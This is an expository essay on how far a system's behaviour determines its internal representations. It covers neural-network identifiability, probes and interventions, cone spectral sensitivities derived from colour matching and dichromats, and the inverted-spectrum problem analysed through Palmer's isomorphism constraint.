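# What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a system's internal representations

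## Behaviour, representation, and what it means to determine one from the other

An internal representation is a state, or a pattern of states, inside a mind, a brain or a machine that carries information about something and that later processing can use. One example is the firing pattern in a rat's brain that varies with the rat's place in a maze. Another is the list of numbers that an image classifier computes from a photograph before it gives its answer. Researchers who study people, animals and AI models want to know which representations a system has, but very often they can observe only its behaviour, such as the answers a person gives or the text a language model returns. The question of how much behaviour can reveal is old, and it has a fairly exact answer that takes the same form for colour vision as for neural networks.

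In a black-box test, the tester sets a system's inputs and records only its outputs, which can include their timing. The term comes from electrical engineering, where an engineer had to work out the contents of a sealed box using only its terminals. White-box access means being able to read or change the system's internal states. People who evaluate AI models use a finer scale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include a middle "grey-box" level, at which an evaluator sees some internals, and note that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. The two-way division is enough for questions about representations. It counts a language model's probabilities for the next word as outputs and the activations of its hidden units, which are the numbers those units compute along the way, as internal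 states.

Researchers disagree about how much a state must do to count as a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguish four properties that people conflate. A state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages can process, and later stages may actually use it. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, contain the identity of the object in view, which is useful, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple readout could extract it. Some writers require actual use. Harding's criteria for language networks, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require that a pattern of activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information for its task.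 The definition given above is weaker because it requires only that the information be available.

### An encoding and a readout

We can split almost any system that turns inputs into outputs into two stages. An encoding h turns the input x into an internal state h(x), and a readout c turns that state into the output c(h(x)). In an image classifier, h might be every layer except the last, and c the last layer.

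Now take any invertible map A, meaning a transformation of the internal states that a second transformation, A⁻¹, exactly undoes. Replace the encoding with h′(x) = A(h(x)) and the readout with c′(s) = c(A⁻¹(s)). For every input x,

c′(h′(x)) = c(A⁻¹(A(h(x)))) = c(h(x)).

Applying A changes the internal states, perhaps beyond recognition, but leaves every output the same. A might rotate, stretch or shuffle the states, and no amount of testing would reveal a difference between the old system and the new one. Unless something else rules out the altered system, behaviour can determine h only up to a transformation, which means it leaves open a known family of changes that all give the same outputs.

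Behaviour does constrain the internal states, though. If the readout is not random and no signal bypasses h, two inputs that put the system into the same internal state must get the same output. Inputs that get different outputs must therefore have different internal states. This means behaviour sets a minimum on the information inside the system, but no maximum.

### Three networks that add

Three small networks make this concrete. Each takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs their sum.

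| Hidden units | Readout | State for input (3, 5) | State for input (6, 2) | Output for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, x2) | add the two units | (3, 5) | (6, 2) | 8 |
| (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) | copy the first unit, ignore the second | (8, −2) | (8, 4) | 8 |
| x1 + x2 | copy the unit | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The invertible map A(u, v) = (u + v, u − v) turns the state of the network that stores x1 and x2 into the state of the network that stores their sum and difference. Its inverse takes a sum s and a difference d back to ((s + d)/2, (s − d)/2). Adding those two numbers gives s, so the readout "add the two units" in the first network becomes "copy the first unit" in the second. No invertible map relates the one-unit network to the other two, because its state is 8 for both (3, 5) and (6, 2), and no operation on 8 can recover which input produced it.

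An experimenter who sees only the outputs can conclude that the sum is recoverable inside all three networks, because the readout recovers it in each. The outputs do not show whether the difference x1 − x2 is also present. The difference is spread over two units in the network that stores the inputs, has its own unit in the sum-and-difference network, and is absent from the one-unit network.

White-box access would settle this quickly. A probe, a simple classifier or other readout trained to recover a chosen variable from a network's activations, would find the difference between the inputs in the two larger networks but not in the smallest. An intervention, a change made to see what it affects, would distinguish the two larger networks. Setting the second unit to zero on the input (3, 5) makes the network that stores the inputs output 3 instead of 8, while the sum-and-difference network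 still outputs 8. The second unit of the sum-and-difference network is the kind of state that Baker and colleagues allow for, one that is easy to read but has no effect on the system's behaviour.

### The criterion

What behaviour determines depends on the candidate class, which is the set of systems that the investigator is willing to consider as possible explanations. Two candidates are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs in every experiment of the kind under discussion. A property is behaviourally determinable, relative to that class and those experiments, exactly when any two behaviourally equivalent candidates either both have it or both lack it.

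Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, stated this idea for statistical models in economics and psychology. Under their definition, a model identifies a characteristic if that characteristic has the same value in all of the model's structures that would generate the same observations. Bellman and Åström (1970), in *On Structural Identifiability*, applied the idea to systems known by their inputs and outputs, and asked in particular which experiments would uniquely determine the internal couplings. The best-known version for perception is the psychologist Stephen Palmer's "isomorphism constraint" on colour experience.

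The class and the experiments in the definition both matter. Suppose someone who knows how the adding networks were built can exclude the one-unit design. The two remaining candidates both carry the difference, so that person can determine that the network carries it without running a new test, but still can't determine its format.

Koopmans and Reiersol give a less obvious case. Two quantities lie on a straight line, and an observer who measures both with normally distributed errors wants to find the line's slope. If the true values are also normally distributed, no amount of data can determine the slope, because for any slope some choice of variances reproduces the observations exactly. The observations do determine the slope if the true values are not normal, at least where certain higher moments exist. An assumption about the shape of a hidden distribution can therefore determine whether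 a different hidden property is discoverable. Koopmans and Reiersol wrote that the class should be based on prior knowledge of the phenomenon and perhaps on simplicity, and "not on the desire for identifiability" of whatever the researcher cares about.

A commenter on the forum post *when does external behaviour imply interal structure* gives a more everyday example. A box has a red button on top and a wire coming out of the side, and the wire carries current while someone presses the button. The button could be a switch, which is the obvious guess, or it could send a radio signal to a nearby receiver, which runs some computation and radios back an instruction to close the circuit. Both mechanisms produce the same record of presses and currents. Concluding that the button is a switch requires narrowing the class of possible mechanisms, for example by assuming that the builder used the simplest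 one that would work.

The post's author replied that one could also widen the experiments and time the delay between press and current. This helps less than it seems to, because a switch with a delay circuit could imitate the radio. Timing rules out the switch only if the class contains no switches that slow. Putting the box in a metal enclosure would be a better experiment, because it interferes with the radio link and should not affect an ordinary switch, though a sceptic could still propose a cable.

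Information about resources can help in a similar way. In the same post, an unknown program adds pairs of numbers of up to ten digits. It could calculate each answer or look it up, and its outputs would be the same. But a lookup table would need about 10²⁰ entries, so anyone who knows that the program is short can rule it out. To tell a program with memory from one without, the author suggests a task in which the program has to repeat the last number it received. In that case, a richer set of inputs is enough to distinguish the two without looking inside.

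### Untried inputs and equivalent systems

Finite testing and equivalence are different limits that are easy to confuse. A tester can try only a finite number of inputs, and the system might do something unexpected on the next one. More tests reduce this limitation, but they cannot distinguish equivalent candidates, which also agree on every untried input.

The adding networks show the gap between determining a system's behaviour and determining its representations. Suppose the investigator knows that the output has the form w1x1 + w2x2. Two tests, (1, 0) and (0, 1), give the two weights and so the output for every possible input. All three networks still fit the results, and further input-output tests cannot distinguish them.

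How much a finite set of tests can reveal also depends on the class of candidate networks. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, consider networks with q adjustable parameters whose units compute analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 test inputs, any two such networks that agree on the tests agree on all inputs. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, no finite set of tests is enough, because a network with three hidden units can produce a small triangular bump between any two neighbouring test points. Random testing can give an approximation for ReLU networks. With enough samples, any network in the class that matches the target on all of them is probably close to it on average. None of this is practical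 for large models. A network with a billion parameters would need about two billion tests with perfectly precise outputs, and Sarangi and colleagues remark that 2q + 1 is far more tests than people use in practice.

If a system is known to belong to a narrow enough class, knowing its whole input–output function can make it possible to work out its internals. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that the output function of a network of tanh units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function, determines both its architecture and its weights, up to what *Functional Dimension of Feedfoward ReLU neural networks* (2022) describes as a finite group of obvious symmetries. For instance, reordering the hidden units, or flipping the signs of the weights both into and out of a unit, leaves the output unchanged. In ReLU networks, one can also multiply the weights into a unit by any positive number and divide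 the weights out of it by the same number without changing the output.

These theorems hold only under certain conditions. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* has to exclude networks in which two hidden units do an identical job, because the output then depends only on the total of their outgoing weights. It also assumes that no weight is zero. The sum-and-difference network violates this second condition, because the weight from its idle unit to the output is zero. So the theorem assumes, rather than proves, that a network has no idle units. The assumption is mild for weights produced by random training, which are rarely exactly zero. But a weight very close to zero leaves a unit nearly idle, and one could not distinguish it from a fully idle unit using outputs recorded to a few decimal places.

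### Accurate predictions and what they leave open

In supervised learning, researchers train a model on inputs paired with correct answers and judge it by its predictions. But they often also describe its representations as, for example, compressed or free of irrelevant detail. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) asks which of these descriptions the predictions can support. The paper's theorem applies the criterion above to pairs of an encoding h and a readout c. The predictor determines a property of h exactly when that property is the same for every admissible pair with the same composite c(h(x)).

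The obstacle is simple to build. Take any pair, append some further quantity q(x) to the representation, and let the readout ignore it:

h_q(x) = (h(x), q(x)),  c_q(u, v) = c(u).

Adding q(x) = x1 − x2 to the one-unit adder's representation gives the sum-and-difference adder and leaves every prediction the same. In any class of models that allows such additions, we cannot infer from predictions that a representation is compact or that it has discarded anything. An overall accuracy score is even less informative, because models with different predictions can have the same score.

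Restricting the class of admissible systems can make a property of the internal state determinable from behaviour. Suppose every admissible readout must give different outputs for different internal states. Then a change to the input leaves the internal state unchanged exactly when it leaves the output unchanged, which a black-box test can check. Swapping x1 and x2 never alters the sum, so under this assumption one could infer that the swap never alters the hidden state. This inference is correct for the one-unit adder. It would be wrong for the other two, which violate the assumption, because the swap changes the hidden state from (3, 5) to (5, 3) in one and from (8, −2) to (8, 2) in the other.

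Sevetlidis also ran the construction on real networks. One was an image network trained to detect smiles in CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of celebrities, with 93% accuracy. Sevetlidis took the labels for CelebA's 39 other attributes, appended each in turn to the network's 512-number representation, with a readout that ignored the addition, and trained linear probes for the attribute before and after. The probes' AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by an average of 0.137, reaching 1.000 for all 39 attributes, while the smile predictions did not change. Appending random numbers or shuffled labels made practically no difference to the probes' AUC.

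The perfect scores are expected because the experimenter wrote the answers into the representation, so they don't show what training does by itself. Before those additions, a probe could already detect eyeglasses with an AUC of 0.973, even though the network's smile training had never used the eyeglasses labels. The AUC for big lips was only 0.680. Some of that information may come from the network's earlier training on general photographs. Either way, someone who saw only the smile predictions would have had no good way to guess which attributes were easy to read.

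A second study let training determine the representations. Sevetlidis trained the same kind of network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures whose backgrounds show water or land. He used five different objectives, with ten runs each, and chose versions with similar performance; average test accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 89.0%. The networks' internal representations differed a great deal. Their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a representation varies, averaged 35.7 after ordinary training and about 1.9 under an objective that forced the information through a narrow bottleneck. Probes trained to identify the background from these representations scored 88.7% and 82.1% respectively.

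This is weaker evidence than the algebra, because networks with similar accuracy can still behave differently. Average accuracy on each network's worst combination of bird and background ranged from 54.5% to 63.1% across the objectives, with large variation between runs. The networks may well have made different mistakes, and a black-box test aimed at the rare combinations might have distinguished some of them. Measuring how much trained networks can differ internally when their outputs match requires comparing the networks input by input.

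## Colour matching and the receptors of the eye

Nineteenth-century physicists worked out how many independent signals the eye takes from light by asking people whether two lights looked the same. They could not look inside a living eye to check what it represents, as researchers can with a trained network. The judgements did not reveal which wavelengths each kind of receptor responds to, because different sets of receptor sensitivities, related by an invertible map, predict the same matches. Behaviour leaves a network's hidden units undetermined for the same reason.

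### The matching experiment

In a typical experiment, the observer looks at a disc that shows a test light, often of a single wavelength, in one half and a mixture of three "primary" lights in the other. The observer adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the halves look identical. W. S. Stiles and J. M. Burch, who published the most comprehensive set of matches in 1959, tested 49 people with primaries at 645 nanometres (red), 526 nm (green) and 444 nm (blue).

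Some lights, such as a greenish-blue light of 490 nm, are more saturated than any mixture of these three primaries, so no mixture can match them. Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, explain that the observer instead adds some of the red primary to the test light and matches the result with green and blue. The experimenter then records the red as a negative amount. With this allowance, people with normal colour vision can match every light with three primaries, but not with two, provided that none of the three matches a mixture of the others.

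Metamers are lights that look the same but differ physically, such as a yellow light of one wavelength and a suitable mixture of red and green light.

In 1802, Thomas Young proposed that the retina has three types of light-sensitive receptor, to explain why colour matching needs three lights. To measure colour matches, James Clerk Maxwell built an apparatus in which an observer matched daylight with sets of three spectral lights, and he tabulated the results for himself and his wife (Wandell, Goossens and Brainard, 2024, *Deriving the cone fundamentals*). The physicist David Brewster thought that colour was a physical property of light, which would mean that lights that look the same are physically the same. Maxwell showed that putting a coloured filter between the eye and two matched lights could break the match, which would be impossible if the lights were identical.

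### What a match reveals

Let s be a list of a light's energy at each wavelength. Sampling from 380 to 780 nm in steps of 5 nm gives 81 numbers. Cones are the receptors that people use in daylight. Let C be a matrix whose rows each give the sensitivity of one type of cone at the 81 wavelengths. Then C s lists the amount of light that each type catches.

Cones obey a principle called univariance: a cone's response depends on how many photons it absorbs and not on their wavelengths. A single cone therefore can't distinguish a dim light at a wavelength it absorbs well from a brighter light at one it absorbs poorly. If two lights produce equal catches in every type of cone, nothing later in the visual system can recover the difference. And if later stages preserve every difference in the catches, two lights match exactly when

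C s1 = C s2, or equivalently C(s1 − s2) = 0.

Colour matching therefore reveals the differences between lights that C discards. If C has three independent rows, it discards 78 of the 81 dimensions.

This is also why three primaries suffice. If the columns of a matrix P are the spectra of the primaries, and a is the list of their intensities, then a match to the light s requires C P a = C s. Since CP is an invertible three-by-three matrix, there is always one solution, a = (CP)⁻¹C s, although some of the intensities may be negative. Two primaries would be enough for an eye with only two types of cone, while three would usually fail for an eye with four independent types.

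Here, matching determines the number of independent signals that reach the observer's judgement. The eye contains more types of receptor than that. Rods, which serve vision in dim light, are a fourth type, and Stiles and Burch kept their lights bright to limit the rods' influence. Matching would also miss a type of cone whose signals were lost at later stages, or one whose sensitivity was a weighted sum of the others'. So three is the minimum number of receptor types, and concluding that there are three types of cone requires some further assumption about the eye.

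Behaviour provides some evidence that the limit arises early in the visual system. Wandell and colleagues note that two matched lights generally still match if the experimenter changes their surroundings or makes them flicker, even though both may look different from before. One would expect this if the difference between the lights is already lost at the cones.

### The three-by-three ambiguity

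Suppose another eye has sensitivities MC, where M is any invertible three-by-three matrix. If C s1 = C s2, then MC s1 = MC s2, and multiplying by M⁻¹ shows the converse, so the two eyes make exactly the same matches.

A toy eye with two types of receptor and three wavelengths shows how this works. Its sensitivities are

C = [[1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1]].

Suppose an eye has two receptors with sensitivities (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The light (2, 1, 2) gives catches of 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. The light (1, 2, 1) also gives 3 and 3, so the two lights match. A second eye has the same first receptor, but its second receptor is the sum of the first eye's two, which gives the rows (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1). The first light's catches are now 3 and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and the second's are 3 and 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so the lights still match. Both eyes discard differences proportional to (1, −1, 1) and no others, so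 no matching experiment could distinguish the two eyes.

Knowing that a receptor can't have negative sensitivity narrows the possibilities a little. It rules out a row such as (1, 0, −1), the difference between the two original rows, but not (1, 2, 1).

In the real experiment, the unknown matrix is CP, whose entries are the sensitivities of each of the three cone types to each of the three primaries. The observer's settings give the three curves in (CP)⁻¹C, which colour scientists call colour matching functions, and multiplying these by CP recovers C. Stockman, MacLeod and Johnson (1993), in *Spectral sensitivities of the human cones*, point out that the nine entries of CP are unknown. Stockman and Sharpe (2000), in *The spectral sensitivities of the middle- and long-wavelength-sensitive cones*, reduce the nine unknowns to five. One entry is effectively zero because short-wavelength cones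 hardly respond to the red primary, and three more can be dropped because the overall height of each curve rarely matters. Matches by observers with normal colour vision can't supply the remaining five. A similar linear ambiguity affects attempts to infer a language model's internal vectors from its word probabilities.

Much of colour technology works without the missing numbers. A camera or screen has to produce lights that match, and any MC is as good as C for this purpose. But C is necessary for studying the receptors themselves, perhaps to predict the effects of an eye disease.

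### König's assumption

In the 1880s Arthur König and Conrad Dieterici used dichromats to narrow the choice of M. Dichromats are colour-blind people who need only two primaries to match any light. König assumed that a dichromat lacks one type of cone and that the other two are the same as in a normal eye.

The toy eye shows how a colour-blind person's matches can distinguish two eyes that a normal person's matches can't. Suppose someone has lost the first receptor of the original eye and has only (0, 1, 1) left. For that person, one unit of the second wavelength matches one unit of the third. Someone who had lost the first receptor of the altered eye would have only (1, 2, 1) left, and would need two units of the third wavelength to match one unit of the second.

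But this conclusion depends on the assumption. If a colour-blind person had both of the original receptors and the nerves added their signals together, that person would make the same matches as someone with a (1, 2, 1) receptor, without having one. Nineteenth-century scientists considered whether dichromats had all three pigments and fused nerve connections.

Wandell and colleagues give a modern version of König's inference that uses dichromats' matches alone. They treat each cone type's sensitivity curve as a point in a space with one dimension per wavelength. A protanope lacks long-wavelength cones, so a protanope's matches determine the plane that contains the middle and short curves. A tritanope lacks short-wavelength cones, so a tritanope's matches determine the plane that contains the long and middle curves. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the shape of the middle curve but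 not its height. A deuteranope, who lacks middle-wavelength cones, provides a third plane, and its intersections with the first two give the short and long curves in the same way. The calculation works even if nobody knows which primaries the experimenters used.

The method was applied to colour matches from the 1930s to the 1950s and gave curves within about 0.1 log units, or roughly 26%, of the current international standard over most of the spectrum. That is good agreement for such old data, though the errors were larger at short wavelengths for the long- and middle-wavelength cones. Nobody had tested the observers' genes, and Wandell and colleagues had to replace one implausible curve with the corresponding curve from another group of dichromats.

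### Testing the assumption

There were reasons to doubt König. Stockman and colleagues list several, including that many protanopes and deuteranopes have some three-dimensional colour vision in the outer parts of the retina. Some optical measurements of single cones also implied much more sensitivity at the ends of the spectrum than dichromats have.

Their own test was still a black-box one, but it measured detection thresholds instead of colour matches. They alternated a deep red background with a blue one and measured how bright a rapidly flickering light had to be for the observer to see it just after each change. A switch from blue to red temporarily suppresses the long-wavelength cones much more than the middle-wavelength ones, so detection depends on the middle ones, and the opposite switch isolates the long ones. The middle-cone curves of 11 people with normal vision agreed with those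 of two protanopes, and the long-cone curves of 12 agreed with those of four deuteranopes. Detection thresholds can therefore provide information about individual cone types that matches do not, although the inference needs its own assumption that the background stops the unwanted cones from contributing to detection.

By then, physiologists had also measured cones directly. *Spectral sensitivity of cones of the monkey Macaca fascicularis* (1987) reports recordings of the electrical currents of 41 single cones. The size and shape of the response to a flash depended on the number of photons absorbed and not on their wavelength, which confirmed univariance. The monkey curves also predicted the human matches of Stiles and Burch well. *Spectral sensitivity of human cone photoreceptors* (1987) reports similar recordings from human cones. For *Absorption spectra of human cone pigments* (1992),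 researchers put the human pigment genes into cultured cells and measured the light the resulting pigments absorbed. The final row below gives the pigment peaks that Stockman and Rider derive from the international standard, which is based on matches and thresholds.

| Evidence | Short peak (nm) | Middle peak (nm) | Long peak (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currents in monkey cones | 430 | 531 | 561 |
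| Currents in human cones | – | 530 | 560 |
| Human pigments from cultured cells | 426 | 530 | 552 or 557, depending on the gene variant |
| Human behaviour | 417 | 530 | 552 |

The middle-wavelength peaks agree almost perfectly, but the short-wavelength peaks agree less well. The lens may be part of the reason. It lets through only about 1.7% of light at 400 nm, so inferring the short-wavelength pigment from behaviour requires a very large correction.

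The genetic evidence supports König's assumption for many dichromats but not all. Earlier researchers had measured pigments in living eyes by reflected light and found that dichromats lack one, which counts against the fused-nerve explanation. In *Molecular Genetics of Inherited Variation in Human Color Vision* (1986), Nathans, Piantanida and colleagues then compared the pigment genes of 25 men with unusual colour vision. Of the 15 dichromats, 14 had a DNA pattern visibly different from normal. All nine who lacked green sensitivity were missing a characteristic fragment of the green pigment gene but still had the fragments of the red one.

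However, losing one pigment does not guarantee that the others are normal. *Red, green, and red-green hybrid pigments in the human retina* (1998) reports gene sequences from 41 dichromats who each had a single pigment gene on the X chromosome, which carries the genes for the red and green pigments. About 54% of the protanopes in this single-gene group, and about 19% of all protanopes, had a hybrid of the red and green genes that codes for an abnormal pigment. König's assumption is false for protanopes with this hybrid gene, and he could not have discovered that from their matches alone.

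Stockman and Sharpe dealt with this by choosing dichromats (nine protanopes and 20 deuteranopes) whose genes code for normal pigments. They used their sensitivities to find the missing entries of the matrix, and the International Commission on Illumination later adopted the resulting curves as its standard. Even the normal long-wavelength cone has two common versions, which differ by about 2.7 nm, so the standard curve is an average over the population.

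### Stimulating one type of cone

Ordinary lights can produce only some of the responses the cones are capable of. The middle cones' sensitivity curve lies between the other two and overlaps them, so any light that excites the middle cones also excites others. Matching experiments with ordinary lights therefore can't show what would happen if the middle cones responded alone.

Stimulating the receptors directly would also distinguish the two toy eyes. Exciting only the first receptor produces the state (1, 0). In the original eye, this matches one unit of the first wavelength. In the altered eye, one unit of the first wavelength produces (1, 1), and no light can produce (1, 0), because the second receptor catches everything the first one does. An observer with the altered eye would have to add one unit of the third wavelength, which contributes (0, 1), to the stimulated patch to match the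 first wavelength.

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, did something close to this in people. They mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones by type in a small patch of each person's retina. They then tracked the eye's movements and fired about 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second at chosen cones. Aiming only at the middle cones produced a colour they named "olo". Participants described it as teal, green or blue-green, and rated its saturation 4 out of 4, against an average of 2.9 for nearly pure spectral lights of a similar hue.

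The matches are better evidence than the descriptions. Five people made 222 matches across the conditions. Everyone who compared olo with the most saturated natural teals, at 501 to 512 nm, had to add white light to olo to make the two match. Olo therefore lies outside the range of colours that ordinary light can produce, as the overlap between the cone curves predicts. When the researchers aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, the colour went back to that of the laser, so the effect depended on which cells the light hit. With accurate aim, a single 543 nm laser, which normally looks green, could produce colours from orange to blue-green.

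Fong and colleagues estimate that the targeted cone captured only a third of the light that cones absorbed, and that neighbouring cones captured the rest. Three of the five participants were also authors, though they did not know which condition they were seeing. The method is much too imprecise to replace the measured cone curves, which the researchers used to calculate where olo lies.

It also doesn't follow that a cone's type determines the colour a person sees. Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues aimed light at individual cones and asked people what colour they saw (*Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, 2019). The cone's type partly predicted the answers, but the answers varied considerably even between cones of the same type in the same eye. Knowing the cone curves of two people who make identical matches doesn't tell us whether they have the same colour experiences.

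## Inverted colours and the isomorphism constraint

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke imagined that a violet gives one man the colour experience that a marigold gives another, and vice versa. Both men learned their colour words from the same flowers, so both call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and they sort flowers equally well. Locke thought nobody could discover the difference, because one man's mind can't pass into another man's body to see what appears there. He suspected, though, that people's experiences are much alike. Philosophers now call his case the inverted spectrum.

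Colour matching can't detect an inverted spectrum. Let e(x) be the experience that a light x produces in one person, and suppose that the same light produces T(e(x)) in another, where T is a one-to-one swap of colour experiences. Two lights look the same to the first person exactly when they look the same to the second, so the two people make identical matches. Colour naming can't detect the inversion either, because the second person learns to call blue things "blue" regardless of which experience they produce.

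But people can also report how colours are related. Most would say that orange looks more like red than like green. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer used such reports to work out which colour swaps would escape detection. He treated colour experience as a structure, made up of the experiences and the relations that people report between them, and looked for its symmetries. A symmetry is a one-to-one mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves all the relations and moves some of the elements. If a swap is a symmetry, the person with swapped colours answers every question about those relations as other people do; otherwise, at least one answer will differ.

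The argument treats relation words differently from colour names. It allows a swapped person to say "blue" for an experience that other people would call yellow. But it assumes that when two people say one pair of colours looks more alike than another, they are reporting the same relation between their experiences. Without this assumption, a suitable change in what the swapped person meant by "more alike" could hide any swap.

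### Similarity on the colour circle

Isaac Newton arranged the spectrum in a circle and joined its ends through the purples, which no single wavelength produces. We can give each hue an angle, with red at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°, and suppose that two hues look more alike the smaller the angle between them. An experimenter could collect similarity judgements by showing people three coloured chips and asking which of the first two looks more like the third.

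A swap passes every test of this kind if it preserves the angles between hues. Rotating the circle by an angle α does so, because

(θ₁ + α) − (θ₂ + α) = θ₁ − θ₂.

Reflecting the circle replaces each angle θ with k − θ, for some fixed k. The difference between two hues changes from θ₁ − θ₂ to −(θ₁ − θ₂), which has the same size and the opposite direction. Rotations and reflections are the only swaps that preserve the size of the angle between every pair of hues, but there are infinitely many of each.

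Locke's example is therefore incomplete. If only violet and marigold changed places, marigold would stop looking similar to its neighbours red and yellow, and the man would say so. The other hues have to move too, and reversing the whole rainbow moves them in a way that preserves their similarities. If violet is at about 310°, the reflection θ → 310° − θ exchanges it with red. It also turns blue into an orange at 40° and yellow into a greenish blue at 220°. If the hues formed an ideal circle, similarity judgements could not reveal the reversal.

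### Unique hues

Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but one shade of yellow looks neither reddish nor greenish. People can find it by adjusting the wavelength of a light until they see no red or green in it. Colour scientists call this yellow a unique hue. Red, green and blue also have unique versions, and every other hue looks like a blend of two neighbouring unique hues.

The reversed rainbow fails this test. A light that looks pure yellow to other people looks greenish blue (220°) to the reversed person, who would describe it as a blend of two hues when asked. A rotation by 30° fails for the same reason. Palmer concluded that the inverted spectrum would not work if taken literally as a reversal of the rainbow.

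To satisfy the isomorphism constraint, a colour swap must map each unique hue to a unique hue. If the unique hues are the corners of a square, the possible swaps are the square's symmetries. Excluding the one that changes nothing, there are seven: three rotations and four reflections.

| Swap | Red looks | Yellow looks | Green looks | Blue looks | Possible once lightness counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
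| Rotate 90° | yellow | green | blue | red | no |
| Rotate 180° | green | blue | red | yellow | only if black and white swap too |
| Rotate 270° | blue | red | yellow | green | no |
| Reflect, θ → −θ | red | blue | green | yellow | only if black and white swap too |
| Reflect, θ → 90° − θ | yellow | red | blue | green | no |
| Reflect, θ → 180° − θ | green | yellow | red | blue | yes |
| Reflect, θ → 270° − θ | blue | green | yellow | red | no |

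### Lightness

The circle leaves out lightness, which ranges from black to white. The unique hues are most vivid at different levels of lightness. The most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark, with red and green in between. People can also report this by picking the most vivid chip of each hue and saying which is lightest.

A simple set of coordinates shows what this rules out. Let the three numbers stand for red versus green, yellow versus blue, and light versus dark. The most vivid unique hues are then at roughly

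red (1, 0, 0), green (−1, 0, 0), yellow (0, 1, h), blue (0, −1, −h),

where h is some positive number less than 1. White is at (0, 0, 1) and black at (0, 0, −1).

Any swap that turns red into yellow or blue now fails, because the most vivid red has a middling lightness and the most vivid yellow and blue do not. This rules out four of the seven swaps. Swapping only yellow and blue also fails, because it moves the most vivid yellow to (0, −1, h), a light blue, while the most vivid blue is dark. Swapping black and white as well moves the most vivid yellow to (0, −1, −h), where the most vivid blue was. Swapping only black and white fails, because the most vivid yellow would then be dark.

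Three swaps are left. One exchanges red with green. Another exchanges blue with yellow and black with white. The last does both and so reverses all three axes.

These symmetries are only approximate in real colour space. In the coordinates above, red and green are mirror images, but in reality one may be more vivid than the other, and people may be able to distinguish a different number of shades between red and yellow than between green and yellow. A swap is undetectable in principle only if the symmetry is exact, so precise enough measurements, perhaps from the large sets of similarity ratings that researchers now collect, could detect swaps that these simplified coordinates allow.

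### Colour categories

People also sort colours into categories, and these are less symmetrical than the unique hues. English has eleven basic colour terms. Six name red, green, yellow, blue, black and white, and linguists treat the other five as derived categories, each a blend of two of the six: orange is red with yellow, purple is red with blue, pink is red with white, brown is yellow with black, and grey is black with white.

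Palmer tabulated what each category would become under the three remaining swaps. The row for purple is:

| Category | Normal experience | Red–green swap | Blue–yellow and black–white swap | All three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURPLE | red and blue | green and blue | red and yellow | green and yellow |

To someone with a red–green swap, things people call purple look blue-green. English has a basic term for purple but none for blue-green. The same mismatch occurs with other colours, because three of the five derived categories contain red and none contains green.

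Swapping blue with yellow and black with white does better on this row, because it turns purple into orange, which also has a basic term. But it fails on the rows for pink, which becomes a blend of red and black, and brown, which becomes light blue. Reversing all three axes fails on purple, which becomes yellow-green, a colour with no basic term in English.

Some languages have composite categories, which cover more than one of the six basic colours. One word may mean "red or yellow" and another "green or blue". Swapping red with green turns "red or yellow" into "green or yellow", and swapping blue with yellow and black with white turns it into "red or blue". Neither result matches the other composite category. Reversing all three axes turns "red or yellow" into "green or blue" and vice versa, so this inversion passes a test based on these two composites, although it fails one based on derived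 categories.

Whether any of this would expose a swapped person depends on where the categories come from. Suppose purple is a category because red and blue blend into something people experience as a colour in its own right, while green and blue don't. A person with a red–green swap would then find "purple" an oddly arbitrary word, and careful questions might reveal this. If the category instead comes from language, or from the colours that plums, dyes and flowers happen to have, a swapped child would learn to group the same objects under the same word as everyone else, and would find the grouping just as natural.

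Agreement between languages doesn't settle this, because people everywhere also share much of their environment. Differences between languages provide some evidence that words matter. Russian has a basic term, *goluboy*, for light blue, the colour that brown becomes if blue swaps with yellow and black with white. A category test that looked decisive in English might therefore be less decisive in Russian. Palmer concluded only that the three swaps might work, depending on which categories are relevant.

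### People who might see red as green

A red–green swap might occur naturally. Normal eyes have one pigment in their long-wavelength cones and another in their middle-wavelength cones. On one genetic account of colour blindness, some colour-blind people have the middle-wavelength pigment in both types of cone, and others have the long-wavelength pigment in both. A man who inherited both changes would have each pigment in the cones that normally contain the other.

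His colour matches would be normal. In the notation of the previous section, exchanging the pigments exchanges two rows of the sensitivity matrix C, which is one of the invertible changes that matching can't detect. His experiences could still be different, because later nerve cells compare the signals from different cones. In a simplified model with cone signals L, M and S, these cells compute

red–green = L − M,  yellow–blue = (L + M) − S,  lightness = L + M.

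If the nerve cells keep their usual connections, swapping the pigments swaps L and M. The red–green signal changes from L − M to M − L, so its sign reverses, while the other two signals don't change. This is the same red–green swap that the tests of hue and lightness don't rule out.

However, the argument depends on how the cones are connected to later cells. These connections might form according to the pigment each cone contains, or the brain might learn from experience what each cone's signal means. In either case, the man would have normal vision, with his two types of cone in different places. Long- and middle-wavelength cones seem to differ in little except their pigments, which makes it harder to argue that later cells would distinguish them regardless of pigment.

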